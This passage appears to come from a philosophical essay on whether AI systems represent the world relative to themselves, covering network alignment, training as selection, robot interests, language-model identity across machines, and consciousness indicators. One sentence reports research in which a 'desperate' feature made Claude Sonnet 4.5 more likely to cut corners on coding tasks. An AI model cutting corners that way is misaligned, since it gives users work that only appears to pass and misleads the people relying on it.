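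A model's ratings are also only indirect evidence about its features, because the model may carry information that it doesn't use when asked for a number from 0 to 5. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. The model might have learned something new about the senses, or it might have learned how people use the scale.

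The Umwelt hypothesis would predict this result for a system without a body, but so would the qualified Platonic hypothesis if text contains less information about movement than about pleasantness. Separating the two would require a case in which the text had all the relevant information and the model's features still differed because it had no body. Koepke's long captions come closest, since agreement stopped rising while longer captions were still adding detail, but even a 500-word caption leaves out much of what is in a picture.

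### Why similar geometry doesn't settle content

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even perfect alignment between two networks can't establish that they represent the same things. They start from what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, which also arose for the brain area that responds both to faces and to sockets that look like faces. Two perfectly aligned networks might both respond to horses in poor light as they do to dogs, and their alignment wouldn't settle whether either is mistaken about the horses. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what a network's activity is for and how later parts of the system use it, which comparisons of geometry leave out.

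They also cite Gröger's correction as a practical example of the same problem. That seems wrong, because the correction removes chance similarity between two networks, and even entirely real similarity doesn't determine what either network represents.

Two networks' feature spaces can have the same shape but represent unrelated things. A network that represents wind direction might arrange its activity in a ring, with north next to north-east, and another might arrange hues in a ring, with red next to orange. If someone pairs each hue with a direction in order, every hue's neighbours will match the neighbours of its paired direction. One could object that this pairing is arbitrary, whereas researchers pair a photograph with a caption of the same thing, so both networks are at least responding to the same scenes.

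The objection is fair, but features can differ in content even when the scenes are the same. Suppose two networks see steps 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 metres high. A feature in one network represents the heights, and its activity is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. A feature in the other, which belongs to the long-legged robot, represents each height as a fraction of the 0.70 metres that the robot can climb, and its activity is about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.86. The two sets of numbers differ only in scale, so each step has the same neighbours in both, and CKA would also be perfect because it ignores overall scale. But only the second feature represents the steps in relation to the robot, so it will be wrong if the robot's motors wear out, while the first will still be right.

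Real spaces may be much less regular than a ring or a line. If a space has enough irregular detail, there may be only one way to match its points with those of another space, just as there is only one way to lay a map of Norway's coast over a satellite picture of it. Koepke and colleagues mention attempts to match images with text using only the shapes of the two spaces, and these have worked on restricted collections. They show that geometry can identify which points correspond, but they don't help with the steps, where the correspondence was never in doubt.

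Features with different shapes can have the same content, because geometry is a property of the vehicle, the internal state that carries the content. Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps its count of characters on a twisting curve. Another model might keep its count on a straight line, and both could still represent the number of characters. Likewise, an image network and a language model may both represent cars even when they arrange those representations differently.

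Systems can also agree and still be wrong. Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, considers two robots that estimate when a moving object will reach a given place. Suppose that at 2 seconds, one robot estimates that the object is 6 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second, so it should arrive at 5 seconds. At 3 seconds, the other estimates that it will arrive in 2 more seconds, also at 5 seconds. If the object actually arrives at 7 seconds, both are wrong. This wouldn't matter if the robots only had to move at the same moment, but to catch the object, they need another measurement that connects their estimates to the world, such as the time at which it passes a landmark.

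Networks that share a kind of sensor or a source of training data can make the same error. All eleven depth models that Jiang, Luo and colleagues tested underestimated the distance to boards with printed patterns. Comparing the models would not have revealed the error. The researchers found it because they knew where the boards were.

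## Which artificial systems the perceiver-relative accounts fit

When a network represented steps as fractions of the height the long-legged robot could climb, it was clear whose abilities mattered, because the network belonged to one robot with one set of legs. Philosophers who write about people and animals can likewise assume that a perceiver has a body, needs and a place in the world, but many artificial systems lack some of these.

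### What each account asks of a perceiver

| Account | What a perceiver must have | Example of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance properties (Shoemaker) | Experiences | Disposed to look this way |
| Narcissistic senses (Akins) | Interests, so that things can go well or badly for it | Too cold up here |
| Consumer-based theory (Millikan) | A history of selection | Food |
| Causally indexical concepts (Campbell) | The ability to act | Within reach |
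| Centred content (Egan) | An identity as one individual at a given time | Nearby |

Animals usually meet all five requirements, so nobody had to decide which ones matter. A system that meets none of them can still represent things, but not how those things relate to the system itself. Yetman applies his conditions for representation to any organised physical entity, including a fish or a computer, and they don't include experience or biology.

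### Whether training is selection

On Millikan's theory, the frog's signal represents food because catching food is what kept frogs with that signal alive. A network has no ancestors, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training is a form of artificial selection, in which the pressure to reduce error replaces the pressure to survive. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) makes the same claim about gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly changes each weight $w$ by a small amount:

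$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ measures the error, the fraction is the rate at which the error grows as $w$ increases, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Suppose a robot's network accepts any step lower than a limit $w$. The robot falls if the limit is too high and rejects steps it could climb if the limit is too low, so the error is $(w - 0.70)^2$. With $\eta$ at 0.25, a limit of 0.90 metres changes to 0.80, then to 0.75, and keeps moving towards 0.70 by smaller and smaller amounts.

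*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* mentions the objection that these changes aren't random. A mutation occurs whether or not it helps, while gradient descent calculates which change will help. This difference probably doesn't matter for content. The frog's signal has its function because its effects caused it to persist, and the robot's limit settled near 0.70 because of what happened at other limits. Dretske also held that a signal can acquire a function through learning in a single animal's lifetime, without mutation or death.

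A bigger problem is that training selects the features that reduce the measured error. If engineers train a depth network on distances in metres, its features persist because they help it match those distances, and the network's own body makes no difference. Nearly every learned system has a history of selection, but this history supports perceiver-relative content only if success in training depended on the system's own hardware.

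According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), selection can determine what a state represents only if something in the system already uses that state to guide behaviour. Theories like Millikan's don't explain how this arrangement arises. In a network, engineers supply part of it by connecting each layer to the next and the last layer to the motors. But the weights are random at first, so it's unclear when during training a feature begins to represent something. The theory can still apply to a trained network.

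*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reviews another standard objection, that a creature with no history of selection would have no functions, so its states would have no content, even if it behaved normally. The equivalent for networks would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights. A robot using the file would climb the right steps, but on this theory its features would at first represent nothing. Ordinary copies of a network avoid the problem, because people make them for what the original learned.

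A basic thermostat has a function too, but it comes from a designer rather than from selection. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) compares a thermometer with a rock hanging from a tree. The rock gets wet when it rains and swings when it's windy, so it carries information about the weather, as a thermometer does about temperature, but people make thermometers for that purpose. Müller asks whether this makes a thermometer a representation in itself or only for its makers. The same question applies to trained networks, since engineers choose what to reward. But a breeder's purposes explain why a sheepdog herds sheep, and nobody concludes from this that the dog's eyes represent sheep only for the breeder.

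### Whether a reward or a battery level is an interest

"Too cold up here" makes sense for an animal because losing heat can kill it. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask two questions that help decide whether a machine has anything comparable. They ask whether it can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards of success come from the machine itself. They argue for *enactive* approaches, which treat perception as a skilled activity rather than as building an internal picture. In their view, a network trained on labelled examples fails both tests, because it can't tell whether an answer is right without a label, and people supplied the labels. They say much the same of language models.

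A robot that receives rewards as it acts does better on the first question. It still does badly on the second, because the reward alone doesn't determine what is good for the robot. An engineer could reward it for draining its battery as easily as for keeping the battery charged.

The battery level is a better candidate for an interest, because a flat battery stops the robot whatever the reward is. Suppose a robot has 100 watt-hours left, uses 20 per kilometre, and is 6 kilometres from its charger. It needs 120 watt-hours to get back, so its charge is too low. A robot that used half as much energy would have enough. A feature that represented the charge as too low, and made the robot call for help, would have content that depended on this robot's needs. That content could be false if a faulty gauge made the feature active when the robot had enough charge.

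*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on assessing AI systems for consciousness, describes some theories that require more than this. On these theories, a system must work to keep itself in existence, and its states must be better or worse for it because of how it is organised, not because a reward function makes them so. On such a view, a robot that people charge and repair has little at stake.

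"Interest" can have a weak or a strong sense here. In the weak sense, a system has an interest in a condition if its continued working depends on that condition and it acts to maintain it. The strong sense also requires that what happens matters to the system. The weak sense is enough for narcissistic content, because Akins's argument concerned what a body needs and what its receptors signal, whether or not anyone feels anything. The strong sense is more relevant to moral status.

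### Whether a response can replace an experience

Shoemaker's and Egan's accounts of colour both mention experiences. For a network, we can replace the experience with a response, such as activity along a certain direction. In the Jack and Jill example, the two are equally good at perceiving colours, although red things look to Jack the way green things look to Jill. Suppose two robots sort tomatoes equally well, but their networks respond to tomatoes along different directions because they started training with different random weights. If we define the response by its direction, the robots represent different appearance properties, even though the difference has no effect on what they can do. If we define it by its role in sorting, the robots represent the same property. But then Jack and Jill also represent the same property, and the account misses the difference between them that Shoemaker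 wanted it to capture.

Yetter-Chappell, in *Low-Res Consciousness*, likewise thinks that people can study the structure of an AI's experience, if it has any, but can't know how it feels. That structure includes which details the experience leaves open. When she looks straight ahead, for example, a lavender water bottle at the edge of her view looks coloured without looking any specific colour. A network could have a similar feature that responds equally to things of any hue but not to grey things. Yetter-Chappell would say that this shows only that a representation can leave something open, just as "a man walks into a bar" leaves open how tall he is. She makes the bolder claim that the experience itself can leave the colour open, which a feature's activity can't establish.

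The other accounts don't rely on experiences, so they lose nothing when one considers only the responses.

### Four systems

| Requirement | Thermostat | Frozen image encoder | Walking robot that adapts to damage | Language model on many machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiences | No good evidence | No good evidence | No good evidence | Disputed |
| Interests, in the weak sense | None of its own | None | Yes, if it protects its charge or its legs | Few, if any |
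| A history of selection | No, it has a designer | Yes, for tasks such as matching pictures with text | Yes, for walking | Yes, mainly for predicting text |
| The ability to act | Switches a heater | None | Yes | Writes text and may run programs |
| An identity as one individual | Yes | No, though each picture has its own camera | Yes | Several candidates |

A thermostat is in one place, so its state can have a simple centred content, such as "it is colder than 19 °C here". If someone moved the thermostat to the hall, the same state would concern the hall. But people choose the setting, so the thermostat doesn't represent anything as too cold for itself. It also doesn't represent what it can do. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps switching it on as before, whereas a person who injures an arm can stop thinking of a shelf as "within reach".

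A frozen image encoder, whose weights no longer change, may represent some things as close to the camera. This is a relation to a viewpoint, like the content Hill finds in human vision. The viewpoint belongs to whichever camera took the picture, so nothing is close to the encoder itself. If engineers install the encoder in a robot that takes every picture with its own camera, the controller of the robot's arm might use "close to the camera" to decide when to reach. The encoder's weights are the same, but there is now a perceiver, the robot. The accounts therefore apply to whole systems rather than to networks alone.

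The accounts best fit the long-legged walking robot, whose worn hip motor stopped it from climbing steps 0.60 metres high. If a feature that used to be active for such steps becomes inactive once the robot has adapted, this is good evidence that the feature represents what the robot can climb, because the heights of the steps haven't changed. If the feature stays active and only a limit stored elsewhere in the system changes, the feature more likely represents height. Chandaria and colleagues describe a similar sign, in which the possibilities for action that a system perceives (called *affordances* in psychology) change with its own condition.

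The robot's new limit can have a function even if the robot never had this exact fault in training, because on Millikan's account a mechanism can give functions to new states. A chameleon's skin may match a background that no chameleon has ever sat on, and the new pattern still has the function of hiding the animal. Similarly, if training selected the robot's way of adjusting its limit because the results suited its body at the time, the new limit has the function of suiting the robot's damaged body.

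### One model on many machines

Companies run popular language models on many machines, each with its own copy of the weights, and each machine may handle many conversations at once. Successive messages in one conversation can go to different machines. Suppose one machine, whose processor is at 85 °C, answers a user's first message, and another, whose processor is at 60 °C, answers the second. Whether "my processor is hot" is true depends on what "my" refers to.

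| What "I" refers to | Its own hardware | "My processor is hot" |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every machine with a copy | True of some of its machines and false of others |
| One running copy | The machine it runs on | True on machine 12, false on machine 507 |
| The conversation | Whichever machine is answering | True for the first message, false for the second |
| A single act of processing | The machine that performs it | True or false for that act only |

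Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Chandaria and colleagues report that he also distinguishes a thread, which belongs to one conversation, from a virtual instance, which can last across several. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, a forum post about which part of such a system could have welfare, also considers the base model and each act of processing.

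Egan's account can accommodate Chalmers's answer, because a centred world marks a time as well as an individual. Whenever the model is answering, the conversation is running on some hardware. But if the model writes "my processor is hot", that sentence becomes part of the input for the next message, when it may be false, just as a sign that reads "closed today" may be false if it is still up tomorrow.

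*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses training to give models different conceptions of themselves, including as their weights, as the current instance, or as a whole family of related models. If training can make a model use "I" to mean any of these, the model's description of itself is weak evidence about what it is.

Most of the limits on what a language model can do in a conversation don't depend on which machine runs it. A model that accepts 200,000 tokens can't take in a 250,000-token document all at once on any machine with the same settings. Whether a document is too long is relative to the perceiver, just as whether something is too high to reach is. These limits and any programs the model can use largely determine what it can do, much as a robot's arms and legs determine what it can reach.

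*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) takes a broader view of bodies, counting interfaces, servers, training data and energy grids as the bodies of AI systems. Servers carry a model somewhat as legs carry a robot. But an energy grid supplies many systems at once, so it can't explain how things relate to any particular one.

A language model can also have features that resemble narcissistic signals. Chandaria and colleagues discuss research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which activity associated with the concept "desperate" made the model more likely to cut corners. This activity distinguishes situations that are going badly from others and changes what the model does next. But they point out that failing a coding test doesn't threaten the model's existence, and that the model learned the concept from what people wrote about their own emotions.

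### Words for people's senses and abilities

A model trained only on text learns to use words like "red", "heavy" and "out of reach" without having eyes or arms. The argument that it means the same by them as people do comes from the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who knew the difference. According to Saul Kripke, a name's reference passes along a chain of speakers, so someone who has never met Napoleon can still talk about him. *Making AI Intelligible* makes Kripke's account less centred on human beings so that it can apply to AI systems.

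If a model can join such a chain, its word "heavy", applied to a suitcase, means heavy for people. On Cohen's view, its word "yellow" also concerns perceivers, nearly always human ones. The content of the model's words would then be relative to people as perceivers, not to the model. This could be true even though text-only models are poor at predicting how people rate words for movement, just as Putnam could use "elm" to refer to elms while knowing little about them.

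*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) rejects this conclusion. It argues that words have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. It also rejects the reply that we can simply assume a model defers to other speakers.

Kripke's account gives Hattiangadi and Schoubye some support. He held that to inherit a word's reference, a speaker has to intend to use the word as others do. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, their new use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. A defender of inheritance could try replacing this intention with a function, since training selected the model for continuing texts as people would, which usually requires using names as the writers did. If a user explains that Napoleon is her aardvark, a good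 model will follow her usage. That may be enough for deference if deference just means a reliable disposition to follow other speakers, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a model can follow someone's usage without intending to.

Müller describes a related objection, the widespread belief that an AI system's symbols don't refer to anything because they aren't *grounded*, or connected to things in the world. Inheritance connects the symbols to the world indirectly, through people who have seen elms. Anyone who thinks each speaker needs a direct connection will reject this answer, but would then have to explain how people today can talk about Napoleon, whom they never met.

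A model's output could inherit a meaning even if its features did not, just as a printed sign has a meaning though nothing inside it represents anything. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text. Evidence that a feature concerns people's strength would have to come from how it behaves. For example, if a story describes a 10-kilogram suitcase, a feature for "too heavy to carry" should be inactive when the traveller is an adult and active when the traveller is a four-year-old. Changing the feature's activity should also change whether the model suggests getting help.

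Even then, the feature would be about the traveller's strength. Similarly, when a user asks for a nearby café, the model has to find one near the user, wherever the machine running it is.

### Whether a standpoint requires a body that the world can change

Some researchers think that only something with a body can have a standpoint of its own. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea more precise with a definition. An agent is *sensitive* to a state of the world if that state changes the underlying functions of its sensors, its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) or its actuators (the parts, such as motors, that carry out those actions).

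Let $S$ be the function of the sensor, $\pi$ the policy and $A$ the function of the actuators. The effect of a scene $x$ on what the agent does is then

$$A(\pi(S(x)))$$

A wall in front of a robot changes the reading $S(x)$. Mud on its lens changes $S$ itself, so the same wall produces a different reading. A bent leg changes $A$.

Sensitivity supports the case that a robot has a standpoint. When the world can change a robot's sensors and limbs, how things are can vary separately from how they are for that robot, so the robot has a reason to keep track of both.

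A system needs more than sensitivity to have a standpoint, because rust can change how a thermostat responds to temperature without giving it one. Christov-Moore and colleagues add *mortality*, meaning that the agent can enter states from which it can't recover and will drift towards them unless it acts. Rafiee and Sutton similarly say that living things perceive what is relevant to their survival, and perceive it as helpful or threatening. They contrast this kind of agent with a model trained to predict video, which may learn the sequence of traffic lights perfectly but can't investigate or act when a light breaks down.

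There is also evidence that perception in animals depends on action. *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Pak, 2023) describes an experiment by Held and Hein in which cats learned to recognise a drop-off only if their own movements controlled what they saw. In monkeys, some neurons respond to places defined by the position of an arm, or of a tool the monkey is using. These findings show that an animal's body affects what it learns and how some of its neurons respond, but not that a system needs a body to have a standpoint.

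The main reply to the embodied view is that a simulated body would be enough. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that even ordinary simulated agents are embodied to some degree, because rewards from the environment change their policies. They suggest intermediate cases, such as a simulated agent that must collect a resource to keep its vision sharp. Pak adds that the laws relating movement to sensation apply to any agent that senses and moves in the same way, and defines his terms to cover both simulated and physical spaces.

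Chandaria and colleagues reply that a simulation may not suffice, because its constraints are programmed parameters without the direct causal force of physical ones. This difference could matter for consciousness, but it doesn't seem to matter for content. Engineers often train a walking robot's controller in simulation and then transfer it to a real robot. A feature that distinguished the steps the simulated robot could climb can do the same for the real one. It would be odd to say that the feature began to represent steps as climbable only after the transfer.

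### Embodiment as an indicator of consciousness

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of properties that several theories of consciousness treat as relevant. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reprints it. To have the property they call "embodiment", a system must model how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and use that model in perception or control. It doesn't need living tissue or even a physical body. A simple robot would qualify if it predicted how its camera image would change as it turned and used the prediction to steer.

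*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) proposes using the indicators on the list to adjust how likely one thinks it is that a system is conscious, rather than treating any of them as proof. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* argues that people should suspend judgement even if a system built on current principles had every indicator.

Chandaria and colleagues give the body a larger role. They describe systems at five levels: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, self-maintenance as an organism, and interaction with surroundings. The last two levels contribute 14 of their 37 indicators, including regulating one's own internal state, perceiving affordances, and having a stable viewpoint anchored in a body. Their overall probability that a system is conscious is a weighted average:

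$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,p_i$$

Here $w_i$ is how likely one thinks it is that level $i$ is the one that matters for consciousness, and $p_i$ is the probability that the system has what consciousness would require at that level.

When all levels have equal weight, a thermostat scores 0.000, even though Chandaria and colleagues charitably grant it two indicators. Current language models score 0.397 on an optimistic reading of the evidence and 0.005 on a sceptical one. The optimistic score rises to 0.793 if behaviour and computation get 80% of the weight, and falls to 0.099 if the two levels that concern bodies get 80%. On the optimistic reading, language models score close to 1 for behaviour and computation and close to 0 for everything else, so their overall score is roughly the combined weight of behaviour and computation. Chandaria and colleagues chose the inputs as illustrations, so the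 scores show how much the result depends on one's assumptions and aren't estimates of how likely a language model is to be conscious.

Relational content is weak evidence of experience on either approach. The truck's braking controller might represent an obstacle as too close for the truck to stop in time, and it could also have a function, guide action and belong to one individual, but this would give little reason to think that it feels anything. A computational theory would also require something like the ability to monitor its own processing, and on a theory based on living bodies, experience would depend on what the truck has at stake.

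Chandaria and colleagues point out that even if a system is conscious, it might not deserve moral consideration for its own sake if none of its experiences feel good or bad. They cite Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering: the system must be conscious, experience its states as its own, be capable of negative states, and be unable to recognise those states as mere representations. Having relational content doesn't show that a system meets any of these conditions, and a system can have such content without even representing itself.

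Some philosophers base moral status on something other than consciousness, such as a stake in one's own continued existence. A robot that guards its battery might have such a stake because of its needs, not because it represents a cup as within reach. *Alignment Is Not Enough* argues that people's interactions with AI systems create obligations whether or not the systems are conscious. On that view, the relevant relations are between a chatbot and its users, and these could exist even if the chatbot represented nothing in relation to itself.
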